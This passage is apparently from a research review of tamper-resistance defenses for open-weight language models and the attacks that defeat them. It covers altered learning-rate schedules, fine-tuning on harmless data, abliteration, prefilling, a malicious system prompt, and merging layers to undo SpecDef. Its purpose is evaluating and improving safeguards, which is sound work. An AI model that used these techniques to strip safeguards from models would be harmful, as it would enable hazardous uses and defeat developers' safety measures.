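The fourth change required no training. Testers usually score WMDP by showing the model a bare question and checking which of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most probable as the next token. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format. The model then tended to answer in free text, so people, and separately GPT-4o, read the replies to work out which option it had chosen. Scored this way, the first release of TAR got more than 45% right, compared with about 25% on the standard test, which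 means that anyone asking questions in the ordinary chat format could get much of the knowledge.

This weakness affected only the first release. It arose because the text used to preserve the model's other abilities contained a lot of the biology that TAR was supposed to remove. After the designers cleaned this data and retrained the model, changing the format no longer raised the score.

### Why the attacks on TAR had failed

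In the original attacks that failed, the attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the rest of the training could not repair the damage to the model. With a gentler start, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to about zero.

A model with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker's loss is 25w², so the attacker wants w = 0, and the released model has w = 1. The gradient is 50w. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes w to

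w − 0.1 × 50w = −4w

The weight goes from 1 to −4, then to 16, then to −64, and the loss rises from 25 to more than 100,000. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step halves the weight, and after ten steps the loss is below 0.0001. The steep slope makes large steps overshoot, but it doesn't move the solution, which smaller steps reach easily. Real training is much more complicated, partly because the usual programs rescale the gradients before applying them, so this example illustrates the suspected mechanism but doesn't prove it.

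Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. If training has removed information, further training on unrelated material should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on the text its designers had used to preserve other abilities, which should contain none of the knowledge TAR was meant to remove. The WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. With RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. RepNoise was supposed to change the model more deeply than the thin wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in small models, but this result suggests that it also left much of the harmful ability in place.

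A score of 60% on multiple-choice questions is evidence that the model recovered the knowledge, which is enough to show that TAR had not removed it. The score does not show that the model can explain the knowledge in coherent prose.

### How far the comparison with gradient masking goes

TAR's failure looks a lot like gradient masking in image classifiers. The designers' attacks failed because the defense disrupted the attacker's search, and a modest change to the search got around it. One warning sign was also similar, in that attacks on image classifiers sometimes did better than direct ones when they used less information about the model. With TAR, training on harmless text with the gentler schedule largely restored the knowledge, while some of the original attacks failed even though they trained on hazardous text.

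When an image model's gradients are masked, they are usually close to zero or point in a useless direction. TAR's early gradients were instead very large, and they were probably still useful, because the attack worked once its first steps were small enough.

The second release of TAR scores close to guessing on biology in both prompt formats before anyone attacks it, so it may offer some protection against people who use the model as it comes. A classifier with masked gradients, by contrast, still mislabels altered images. TAR's protection may also be limited, since Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, later found that well-known jailbreaking strategies can get past open-weight safeguards without any fine-tuning.

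The standard of success also differs, because a defense of open weights only has to make attacks difficult enough. If stabilizing the training had taken months of work or a large amount of computing, TAR's instability would have been a real defense, even with all the knowledge still in the weights. But it took only a few repeated runs or a different schedule. Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may still make attacks harder in some cases.

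### What TAR did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the biology model's general ability on MMLU, where it lost a little over 12 points. Qi and colleagues used more tests and found much worse damage. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Without TAR | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
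| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Writing computer programs (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The scores fell because the model often produced nonsense. This probably didn't show up in MMLU scores because a model can do well on MMLU by choosing among four letters, while an arithmetic problem requires several coherent sentences of working.

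The model also answered more harmful requests after its developers added TAR as a safeguard. Qi and colleagues think the training to remove biology knowledge may have undone some of the model's earlier training to refuse such requests. Someone who looked only at the WMDP-Bio score would have concluded that TAR made the model safer in every respect.

Harmless biology suffered too. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and the second release often gave garbled answers. To measure this, they had GPT-2, a small older language model, rate how predictable the answers were. The measure, perplexity, is

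exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability GPT-2 gives to each token of the answer. It was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first release and 16.4 for the second. Converted back into probabilities, GPT-2 gave a typical token about a 26% chance in the original model's answers and about 6% in those of the second release. Cleaning the data had closed the gap in the first release, but the new model was worse at explaining ordinary biology.

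Tamirisa and colleagues had noted in their paper that overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it strongly tamper-resistant but useless. A model that solves 4.8% of school arithmetic problems is close enough to useless that most developers wouldn't want to release it.

### How TAR's designers responded

TAR's designers deserve credit for much of what is known about its weaknesses. Their first version already reported that LoRA attacks broke the defense, although these were only 2 of the 28 attacks and barely affected the average. They published their weights and code, which let others test the same model. They released the corrected model on their own initiative, after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. They then confirmed the finding about random order, found the software fault that caused it, and repeated every attack three times for the final version.

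Tamirisa and colleagues also narrowed their claim. In the August 2024 abstract, they said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they changed this to hundreds. They also shortened the test attacks, which normally ran for 1,000 steps in the first version, and sometimes for 5,000, but normally run for 500 in the final version.

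Most of the breaks that Qi and colleagues found used 1,000 steps, so they don't directly refute the narrower claim. But it's hard to argue that a 500-step limit is realistic. The reasoning in the 2019 guide to testing image defenses implies that very few attackers could run 500 steps but not 1,000.

The final paper also gives a score for each attack, averaged over the three runs. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the score at 30% or below, two raised it to 43 or 44%, and six raised it above 50%. The most successful attack raised it to 68%, almost the score of the undefended model. TAR therefore failed in biology on its designers' own figures, if it is judged by the worst case.

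TAR did better in the other two subjects, which Qi and colleagues did not retest. No attack averaged above 38% in chemistry or 36% in cybersecurity. But the undefended models score only 47.8% and 46.4% on those tests, so the best attacks still recovered about half of the gap between a guessing-level score and the original one.

### Narrower claims

Qi and colleagues say that better versions of both methods may yet work. Their main advice is that designers should claim only what they have tested. Designers should specify which changes to the weights a defense is meant to withstand, much as a safe's rating specifies which tools the safe can resist and for how long. A claim about fine-tuning in general requires tests that vary everything an attacker can vary, including the data, the schedule, the number of steps and the choice between LoRA and full training.

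They ask for attacks that stay within the stated limits but are designed against the particular defense, run with well-tested programs, and repeated with different random orders. The designer should report the worst result as well as the average. In the original TAR evaluation for biology, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations of one approach on one dataset, so the average mostly reflected how TAR did against that approach.

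They also want researchers to be more careful with the word "unlearning". Before claiming that a model has lost some knowledge, a designer should at least check whether the knowledge comes back when the prompt format changes or when the model trains on unrelated data. TAR's first release failed the prompt-format check, and its second release failed the unrelated-data check.

A defense that kept ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally weakening refusals would help many users even if it did nothing against a determined attacker. RepNoise's results with harmless data are discouraging even by this standard. But the harmless examples in those tests came from earlier research on data that weakens safeguards, so a typical user's data would probably do less damage.

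## Do newer defenses withstand attackers who adapt?

In 2026 several groups tested defenses for open-weight models more widely than Qi and colleagues had in 2024. Nearly every defense failed, usually against ordinary attacks not designed to defeat it. The few that partly succeeded either made the model much less capable or held only against weak attacks.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to run nine tampering attacks against 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a built-in defense, and for these the researchers attacked the weights that each defense's designers had published. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, as an ordinary user might, and one alters activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

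For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, or about 7,560 trials in all. Among the combinations that left the model with at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, it kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. For every model, the best attack scored above 0.74. A model whose answers all earned 4 out of 5 for specificity and convincingness would score 0.75.

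The most effective attack, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, did best on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker using either would have been almost as effective. In smaller trials with LoRA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was no safer than the 8-billion-parameter version, with a score of 0.93 compared with 0.83.

Only two of the five published defenses made a visible difference. One of them, CRL, helped against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model with CRL averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under deliberate attacks, both averaged 0.85.

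The other was TAR, which lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model and 10% for guessing. Answers in the wrong format explain 8 of the 27 lost points, and the rest come from wrong answers. TamperBench measures each model's loss of ability from its own starting score, so an attack on the TAR model could count as successful even if the resulting model scored just over 16% on MMLU-Pro, which would make it of little use to an attacker or anyone else.

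Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses using the original papers' settings and applied each to three models. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, yet deliberate attacks still averaged at least 0.70. On two of the three models, Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune ended within 0.04 of the undefended model. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two.

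Several of these defenses were designed to resist weaker attackers, so the researchers also ran a milder test. They limited the attack to 64 training steps on data in which 2% of the examples were harmful, and searched for the defense settings that resisted it best. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster this way cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

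The result on Qwen3-8B could matter to a fine-tuning service, which can enforce limits like these, but not to a developer who publishes the weights.

### What happens if the attacker keeps training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reported in *One Step to the Side* that two attacks designed around the defenses' shared weaknesses defeated every defense they tested. For a later version of the paper, *A Few Steps Further*, they ran a simpler experiment in which they continued an ordinary attack for longer.

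The researchers applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for 72 attacks in all. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each attack, and attacked the four undefended models the same way for comparison.

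By the end of training, harmfulness had risen in all 72 attacks, with StrongREJECT scores up by 0.022 to 0.520 and by 0.372 on average. At the highest learning rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defenses delay harmful fine-tuning but don't prevent it. The delay was often short, with harmfulness in most attacks rising during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

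The experiment also tested whether CTRAP's engineered collapse would survive a longer attack. It did not on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, at the highest learning rate. The harmfulness score rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while accuracy on the general ability questions fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%, so the attacker ended up with a model that still worked.

VAA did better in two cases. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, but general accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the attacker damaged the model. The one clear exception to the general failure was Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, Zephyr with VAA started at only 42.5% on the ability questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Because StrongREJECT rates how useful an answer is, part of the low harmfulness score may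 reflect weaker ability rather than greater resistance to the attack. VAA did not protect Llama-3.1 in this way.

The researchers ran each attack only once, with one random seed. Qi and colleagues had found that repeating a failed attack in a different random order could make it succeed, so a single run can't show that VAA would reliably protect Zephyr. The smallest rises in harmfulness could also be noise, but random variation can't plausibly explain the overall pattern, because harmfulness rose on every model and the average rise was large. The researchers tested no defense that works by removing harmful information, such as RepNoise, and they had adapted SAM-unlearning, a method for removing knowledge, to preserve refusals instead.

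### Attacks that involve no training

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model at all. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two well-known alternatives. In abliteration, the attacker edits the weights to remove an internal signal that the model relies on when it refuses. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. TAR and SEAM guard against fine-tuning, but the model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so these attacks only need to get past its refusals.

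Kuo and colleagues trained both defenses themselves, to protect refusals rather than to remove biology knowledge. They report attack success rates from 16% to 96%, depending on the defense, the model and the set of harmful requests. Abliteration was the most effective attack on the larger models. The highest figures come from a generous count that treats a request as answered if any one of up to 96 versions of the attack succeeds. The table shows results for abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages of requests, with a stricter count alongside.

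| Harmful requests | Defense | No attack | One version, chosen beforehand on other requests | Any of 96 versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 58 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 84 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 30 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 8 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 40 | 77 |

The number of tries matters because the grader makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and suppose these errors are independent. Over 96 tries, the chance of at least one false success is

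1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 62%

Real errors are not independent, so the true inflation is probably much smaller, but the last column is still an upper estimate. The evidence against SEAM doesn't depend on that column. A single version chosen beforehand succeeded 58% and 84% of the time on two of the three sets, and five chosen versions reached 90% on the third. TAR held up much better, and on BeaverTails the single chosen version did barely better than no attack. The figures for TAR are less certain, because elsewhere in the paper the full search succeeds on 62% of the AdvBench requests and only 33% of the HarmBench ones.

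Abliteration hardly changed the models' general ability. SEAM's MMLU score went from 63.0% to 61.5% and TAR's from 47.4% to 48.4%. The undefended model scored 68.0%, so TAR itself had lowered the score by about 20 points.

Kuo and colleagues then proposed their own defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during the developer's training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model with no other defense, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it lowered the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 43.0% and that of abliteration from 99.0% to 67.0%. Defenses against different attacks can therefore complement each other, though a 67% success rate still means weak protection. The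 test used the same kind of abliteration that ART had trained against, so a new variant might succeed more often.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports similar failures on three other models. One had a self-destruction defense, and another had received safety training during pretraining. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed the refusal signal from the model's activations. Both substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. The paper recommends testing a model before release against changes to its prompts, activations and weights, since passing a fine-tuning test is little evidence that it will withstand changes to its prompts or activations.

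### Most of these attacks were not adaptive

Attackers broke the defenses again in these studies, but most of the attacks were generic. TamperBench searched for good settings for each model but didn't change an attack's goal or method to suit the defense. The 72 longer attacks all followed one procedure. Kuo and colleagues took techniques already used on undefended models and searched for the most effective version. The main exception is the pair of attacks in *One Step to the Side*, though even these were designed to beat all the defenses with one method rather than by studying each in turn.

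An adaptive attacker can always fall back on a generic attack, so a defense that loses to a generic attack would also lose to the best adaptive one. Success against generic attacks is weaker evidence. The figures for VAA on Zephyr and TAR on Llama-3 measure only how well those defenses resist attackers who haven't tried to work out how to beat them.

Attackers who adapt to a defense can succeed far more often than those who don't. The defense in *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) plants a decoy signal in the model so that abliteration removes the decoy and leaves the refusals in place. When the attacker accounts for the decoy and re-estimates the refusal signal, the success rate rises back to 65%.

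Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defenses in 2020, nearly all of which their own designers had already tested with some kind of adaptive attack. Most designers of defenses against harmful fine-tuning have not done such tests. Their defenses resemble the image defenses of 2017, when almost no designer tried an adaptive attack.

### What the designers tested

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and found that designers had tested all of them only against an attacker who trains solely for harm and does not account for the defense. Casper and colleagues found that researchers had tested tamper resistance mainly with fine-tuning and had not seriously tried other changes to the weights or activations of defended models. The second and last columns of the table follow these two surveys for the first six rows. The last three rows are defenses from 2026.

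| Defense | Attack designed against it | Fine-tuning attacks that the designers ran | Other attacks that the designers ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLAC, 2022 | No, but the attacker could try 50 combinations of settings | Up to 1,000 steps, against 16 in the simulated attacks | None |
| Vaccine, 2024 | No | 1,000 examples, up to 20% of them harmful | None |
| RepNoise, 2024 | No, but a search over settings found attacks that worked | 1,000 and 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates | None |
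| TAR, 2024 | No, but the designers trained against one attack that had beaten an earlier version | 26 attacks in biology, some of 1,000 steps, against 64 in the simulated attacks | Jailbreak prompts, after fine-tuning |
| Booster, 2024 | No | Harmful examples mixed into a customer's data | None |
| CTRAP, 2025 | No | 100 to 500 harmful examples, or mixed data up to 25% harmful | None |
| ART, 2026 | No, only the kind of attack it trains against | Mixed data, 10% harmful | Abliteration and prefilling |
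| PATCHER, 2026 | Yes | 2,000 steps, against 300 in the simulated attacks, with three sources of harmful data | Jailbreak prompts |
| Fool's Gold, 2026 | Yes | Harmless data, and hazardous data whose accuracy nobody had checked | Abliteration, reinforcement learning and repeated sampling |

Designers were better at varying the length of attacks than their type. They have also been slow to repeat attacks, though PATCHER's designers ran their main attacks five times. TAR's designers started repeating theirs only after outsiders had challenged their results. Outside testers don't always repeat attacks either, and Zloczower and colleagues ran each of theirs only once.

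Casper and colleagues found that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is only several hundred training steps. Part of this apparent gap comes from the difference in units, because an attack that uses eight examples per step gets through 10,000 examples in 1,250 steps. Hossain and colleagues cite the same comparison but give both figures as steps, which makes the gap look larger. A real gap probably remains, since outside tests have overturned specific claims such as those for TAR and RepNoise, but its size is uncertain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which similarly calls tamper-resistant training promising but so far hard to achieve robustly.

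The two newest defenses in the table faced more demanding tests. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates long attacks with little compute. The developer runs a 300-step attack, records how it shifted the weights, and reuses that shift for up to 1,000 steps of defensive training. Simulating only 50 steps gave poor protection, and going beyond 300 brought smaller additional gains.

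PATCHER's protection also depended heavily on the attacker's data. The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the share of a fixed set of requests that it answered harmfully after an attack. When the attacker's examples came from the collection that PATCHER had trained on, the share was 18.2%, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. With a second collection, the shares were 37.1% and 70.4%. With a third, they were 71.4% and 76.1%, so PATCHER gave little more protection than ordinary safety training. The third comparison is the most informative about open weights because an attacker can choose any data.

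In the same tests, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, giving harmful answers to at least 91% of the requests. PATCHER's designers trained these TAR models themselves, so the result is better evidence of how hard TAR is to reproduce than of how well the weights published by TAR's designers hold up.

Fool's Gold assumes that the attacker will remove the model's refusals. The developer trains the model to behave normally while its refusals are intact, but to answer hazardous questions fluently and with a critical error once they are removed. The attacker then can't tell which answers to trust. Russinovich tested this on eight models with requests about chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the targets set in advance. On those seven, between 51% and 90% of the answers contained an error serious enough to make the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than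 without the defense. These figures come from an AI grader, and checks by a human expert suggest that the true gain is about half as large.

Russinovich then tried to get correct answers out of the defended models. Drawing 64 answers to each request and combining the points on which they agreed produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests on one model and 62.5% on another. Further fine-tuning on hazardous material undid much of the defense. The defense fails completely if the undefended original is public, because an attacker can use that instead. It also creates a new risk for innocent people, who may download a modified copy and get false answers stated confidently.

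These results are modest, but they are more useful than a high score against a fixed attack because a developer can use them to see where the defense stops working.

### Why weak testing persists

One reason is that researchers had no common test. Hossain and colleagues compared how the papers on four well-known defenses, including TAR and Vaccine, measured safety and general ability, and found no test that all four had used. Readers therefore couldn't tell which defense was better, and designers could leave out a hard test without anyone noticing. Two toolkits for testing tampering appeared in 2025, but Casper and colleagues judged that neither covered the whole range of attacks. One was an early version of TamperBench, and the full benchmark followed in 2026. Tramèr and colleagues argued that designers learn to pass any fixed test, so a benchmark will not solve the problem alone.

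Testing also takes a lot of computation. To attack an open-weight model, a tester has to run a training job, generate answers from the result and grade them, whereas attacking an image only requires searching for a small change to one picture. The 2026 experiment by Zloczower and colleagues, including the undefended models, took 324,000 training steps and required more than two million graded answers. Trying five options for each of four choices, such as the data and the learning rate, takes 5⁴ = 625 training runs, and doing each run five times takes 3,125. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and point out that nobody yet knows which attacks a tester can safely skip.

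Cost can't be the whole explanation, though. Qi and colleagues exposed serious weaknesses in TAR and RepNoise by running the designers' own attacks five times, and almost any team that can train such a defense could afford to do the same.

Testing is also difficult because breaking each defense takes skilled work. A tester has to understand why ordinary attacks fail and find a way around that, and often has to rebuild the defense first. The experience of Athalye's team with image defenses supports this. The evidence is less direct for fine-tuning defenses. No one has measured how long it takes to develop an adaptive attack on them, and the success of generic attacks suggests that testers haven't often needed one.

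Vaccine and Booster also address a different problem. They were designed for fine-tuning services, where it is reasonable to test with a small share of harmful data.

Publication incentives may matter too, but this is conjecture. Researchers who propose a defense want it to work, and a paper that reports a broken defense may be harder to publish than one that reports success. Carlini and colleagues estimated that ten papers proposed image defenses for every one that re-examined them. Publication incentives could explain that ratio, but the effort of testing could explain it equally well. No study has compared how reviewers treat defense papers with strong and weak tests. There are also counterexamples, since Tamirisa and colleagues reported attacks that broke TAR and still published at a leading conference, and Russinovich put the main failures of Fool's Gold in the paper's abstract.

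Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests could encourage developers to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards. To their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model reported to have undergone harmful fine-tuning tests before its release.

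## What can be proved about the cost of an attack?

Randomized smoothing guarantees an image classifier a minimum accuracy against any attack that changes the image by less than a set amount. The main results for open-weight models instead set upper limits on how much work a defense can force an attacker to do.

The most general ceiling is the cost of doing without the defended weights. An attacker can train a comparable model with no safeguards from scratch, or distill one, which means training a new model to reproduce the released model's outputs. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, put the two costs at the same order of magnitude and conclude that no defense can stop an attacker who can afford either. In symbols,

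cost of the cheapest attack ≤ min(C_pretrain, C_distill)

Henderson and colleagues aimed for this ceiling in 2022 by trying to make a released model no better a starting point than random weights. Distillation copies only what the released model will still output, so an attacker who wants to recover removed knowledge also needs data that contains it.

### Why a steep loss forces small steps

How close a defense can get to the ceiling depends partly on how much it slows the attacker's training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs to make the model harmful without ruining it.

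The number of steps depends on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Let L be the largest curvature, θ₀ the released weights and θ* the weights the attacker is heading for. Ordinary gradient descent brings the slope down to a small value ε within

L² ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε²

steps. For the fastest method that uses only gradients, on a simple bowl-shaped loss, the number grows with the square root of L. If L rises by a factor of 100, the first number rises by 10,000 and the second by 10. Both formulas give a number of steps that is sure to be enough, so they don't prove that every attack on a high-curvature model will be slow.

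A defender could also try to increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖, or to trap the attacker at a bad local minimum. Rosati and colleagues reject both ideas. Fine-tuning usually ends close to where it starts, and earlier attempts to increase the distance failed. Bad minima are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The defender's remaining option is to change L.

A model with two weights shows what curvature does. Its output is w₁w₂, which starts at 1, and the attacker wants 2. The weights (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) give the same output. If the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 2)² and the learning rate is η, one step multiplies the error by approximately

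1 − η(w₁² + w₂²)

The sum of squares is 2 for the first pair and about 16.06 for the second. With η = 0.05, the factors are 0.90 and 0.20, so the unbalanced model learns faster. With η = 0.2, they are 0.60 and −2.21. The balanced model still improves, but the unbalanced model overshoots, and the approximation predicts that its error will keep growing. In an exact calculation, its error grows from 1 to about 5.5 over three steps, then shrinks because the large steps happen to move the weights to a less steep region. With η = 0.3, the unbalanced model diverges. Its output goes from 1 to 5.9, −7.9, −28 and −1,665, while the balanced model reaches 2.02 in two steps.

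An attacker who starts from (4, 1/4) can avoid this by choosing a small learning rate. Steepness in one part of a model slows the attack only if another part needs large steps. Suppose the first two weights are (100, 1/100) and the attacker must also correct a third weight. Each step multiplies that weight's error by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. A safe learning rate is about 1/10,000, so halving the error takes about 6,900 steps. If the first two weights are (1, 1) instead, a learning rate of 1/2 is safe and halves the error in one step.

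### Raising curvature without changing the outputs

SpecDef, a defense by Rosati and colleagues, applies this idea to a language model. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values of each by a number α, such as 10,000, and inserts an extra layer that shrinks the same directions by a factor of α. The two changes cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same. The method needs no training, and treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

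The curvature of the loss comes from a large table of second derivatives. Rosati and colleagues show that parts of this table have the form AWC, where W is one of the model's weight matrices and A and C depend on the rest of the network and the data. They then prove that

largest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of W, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and the angles measure how well the directions of the three matrices line up. Raising σ₁(W) raises the bound in proportion, unless one of the cosines is zero, which makes the bound uninformative. Once α is large enough, any learning rate low enough to be stable is too low for the model to learn anything.

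The researchers tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which an earlier method had removed biology knowledge. With α = 10,000, every attempt to restore the knowledge broke down after about 10 steps, at all five learning rates tried. Three training methods designed to handle uneven curvature also broke down once α was high enough. Scores on general tests changed by at most one point, even with α at one billion, but SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as it blocks attempts to restore the removed knowledge.

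A weak setting of the defense can help the attacker, as in the two-weight example. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning of the ordinary Llama model took 293 steps to reach its target. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 33 steps with a mean harmfulness of 0.67, although at least one of the three broke down. With α = 1,000,000, all the runs broke down and harmfulness stayed below 0.05.

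### How an informed attacker restores fast training

Anyone who notices the extra layer can multiply it into its neighbor, which turns (4, 1/4) back into an ordinary pair of weights. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not try to hide the layer because they had proved that a more general attack would work anyway.

Suppose the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M. Their theorem shows that an attacker can reduce it to

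M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, without changing the outputs. The attacker splits each inflated layer into k layers that share the stretching equally. If M is one million, one added layer for each original layer brings it down to 1,000, and two bring it down to 100. The model grows linearly with k, but the k that the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M, so the defender gains little by making α enormous.

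Experiments on a single protected layer of the Llama model fit the theorem well. One added layer restored training when α was 100,000, two when it was one million, and three when it was one billion. By the formula, singular values were still inflated in these cases by factors of about 316, 100 and 178. All three attacks failed with one layer fewer, where the formula gives factors of 100,000, 1,000 and 1,000. The model could apparently still be trained when the inflation factor was no more than a few hundred.

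The researchers also protected every layer of a model with 360 million parameters. Undoing the strongest version of this protection took 9.30 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.63, and 7.5 seconds per training step instead of 2.7. Without SpecDef, the model lost its safeguards within 10 steps, so the slower attack is still short. A similar increase for a model a thousand times larger could stop a hobbyist, but Rosati and colleagues don't expect it to stop a state weapons program.

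The theorem gives an upper bound on the resources the attack requires, but it does not prove that an attacker needs that much. Rosati and colleagues think general attacks that need fewer resources are unlikely, but merging the layers is such an attack against SpecDef as published.

### Which defenses the theorem covers

A second theorem, which determines how widely the first applies, assumes that a network's inputs are bounded and that its other components, such as activation functions, can't amplify signals much. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Any defense that depends on raising curvature arbitrarily high must therefore enlarge the weights, and the attacker can shrink them again. Most current models fit the assumptions, though an unusual design might not.

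The paper's main text goes further, stating that an attacker can efficiently bypass any mechanism that slows fine-tuning by changing its convergence rate. The proof doesn't support such a broad claim about existing defenses. When Rosati and colleagues measured the weights of models protected by TAR, RepNoise and several other methods, the singular values were close to those of the undefended model, and none exceeded about 15. These defenses therefore don't work by inflating the weights, and the paper's appendix acknowledges that the theorem doesn't rule them out as a class. They seem to flatten the loss specifically around the harmful data. The theorem also doesn't rule out defenses that make each training step take more computation, or that keep the model from ever learning the dangerous information.

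Ordinary fine-tuning defeated the earlier defenses anyway. Rosati and colleagues trained each defended model on hazardous biology until it scored 60% on WMDP-Bio or reached 510 steps. They ran each attack three times at each learning rate. In the table, ELM and RMU remove knowledge without special protection against retraining, and NPO-SAM adds protection against small changes to the weights.

| Defense | Score before attack | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
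| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.2% | 93 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 33 steps |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 steps | 63 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 steps |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would have thought TAR almost unbreakable. At the highest learning rate, none of the nine defenses applied to a finished model lasted more than 66 steps on average. A different model, whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of its training data, lasted 126 steps.

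The researchers also used SpecDef as an attack. Models with higher curvature learn faster when the learning rate is low enough, so the researchers raised the curvature of the defended models slightly before fine-tuning them. RepNoise had held the score to 45.9% for 510 steps, but after this change the model passed 60% in 26 steps. Results against TAR were mixed, with an average final score of 51% and at least one run that broke down.

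### Making every training step expensive

In May 2026, Sakamoto and colleagues, who work at Apple, proposed a defense that raises the cost of each step. They also gave a general definition of a locked model. Let f be the original model, g the locked one, and C_T(f → p) the cost in GPU-hours of the cheapest way to bring f to performance p on task T. The model g is locked with factor κ > 1 if, for every task and every level of performance,

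C_T(g → p) ≥ κ · C_T(f → p)

and if g is almost as good as f on every task before anyone fine-tunes it. The cost includes any trials the attacker spends looking for good settings.

The attacker has the weights, knows how the lock works, and has a budget far below the cost of pretraining or distilling a comparable model. Under the definition, the developer may keep some information private, but the proposed method, DLR-Lock, doesn't rely on a secret. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

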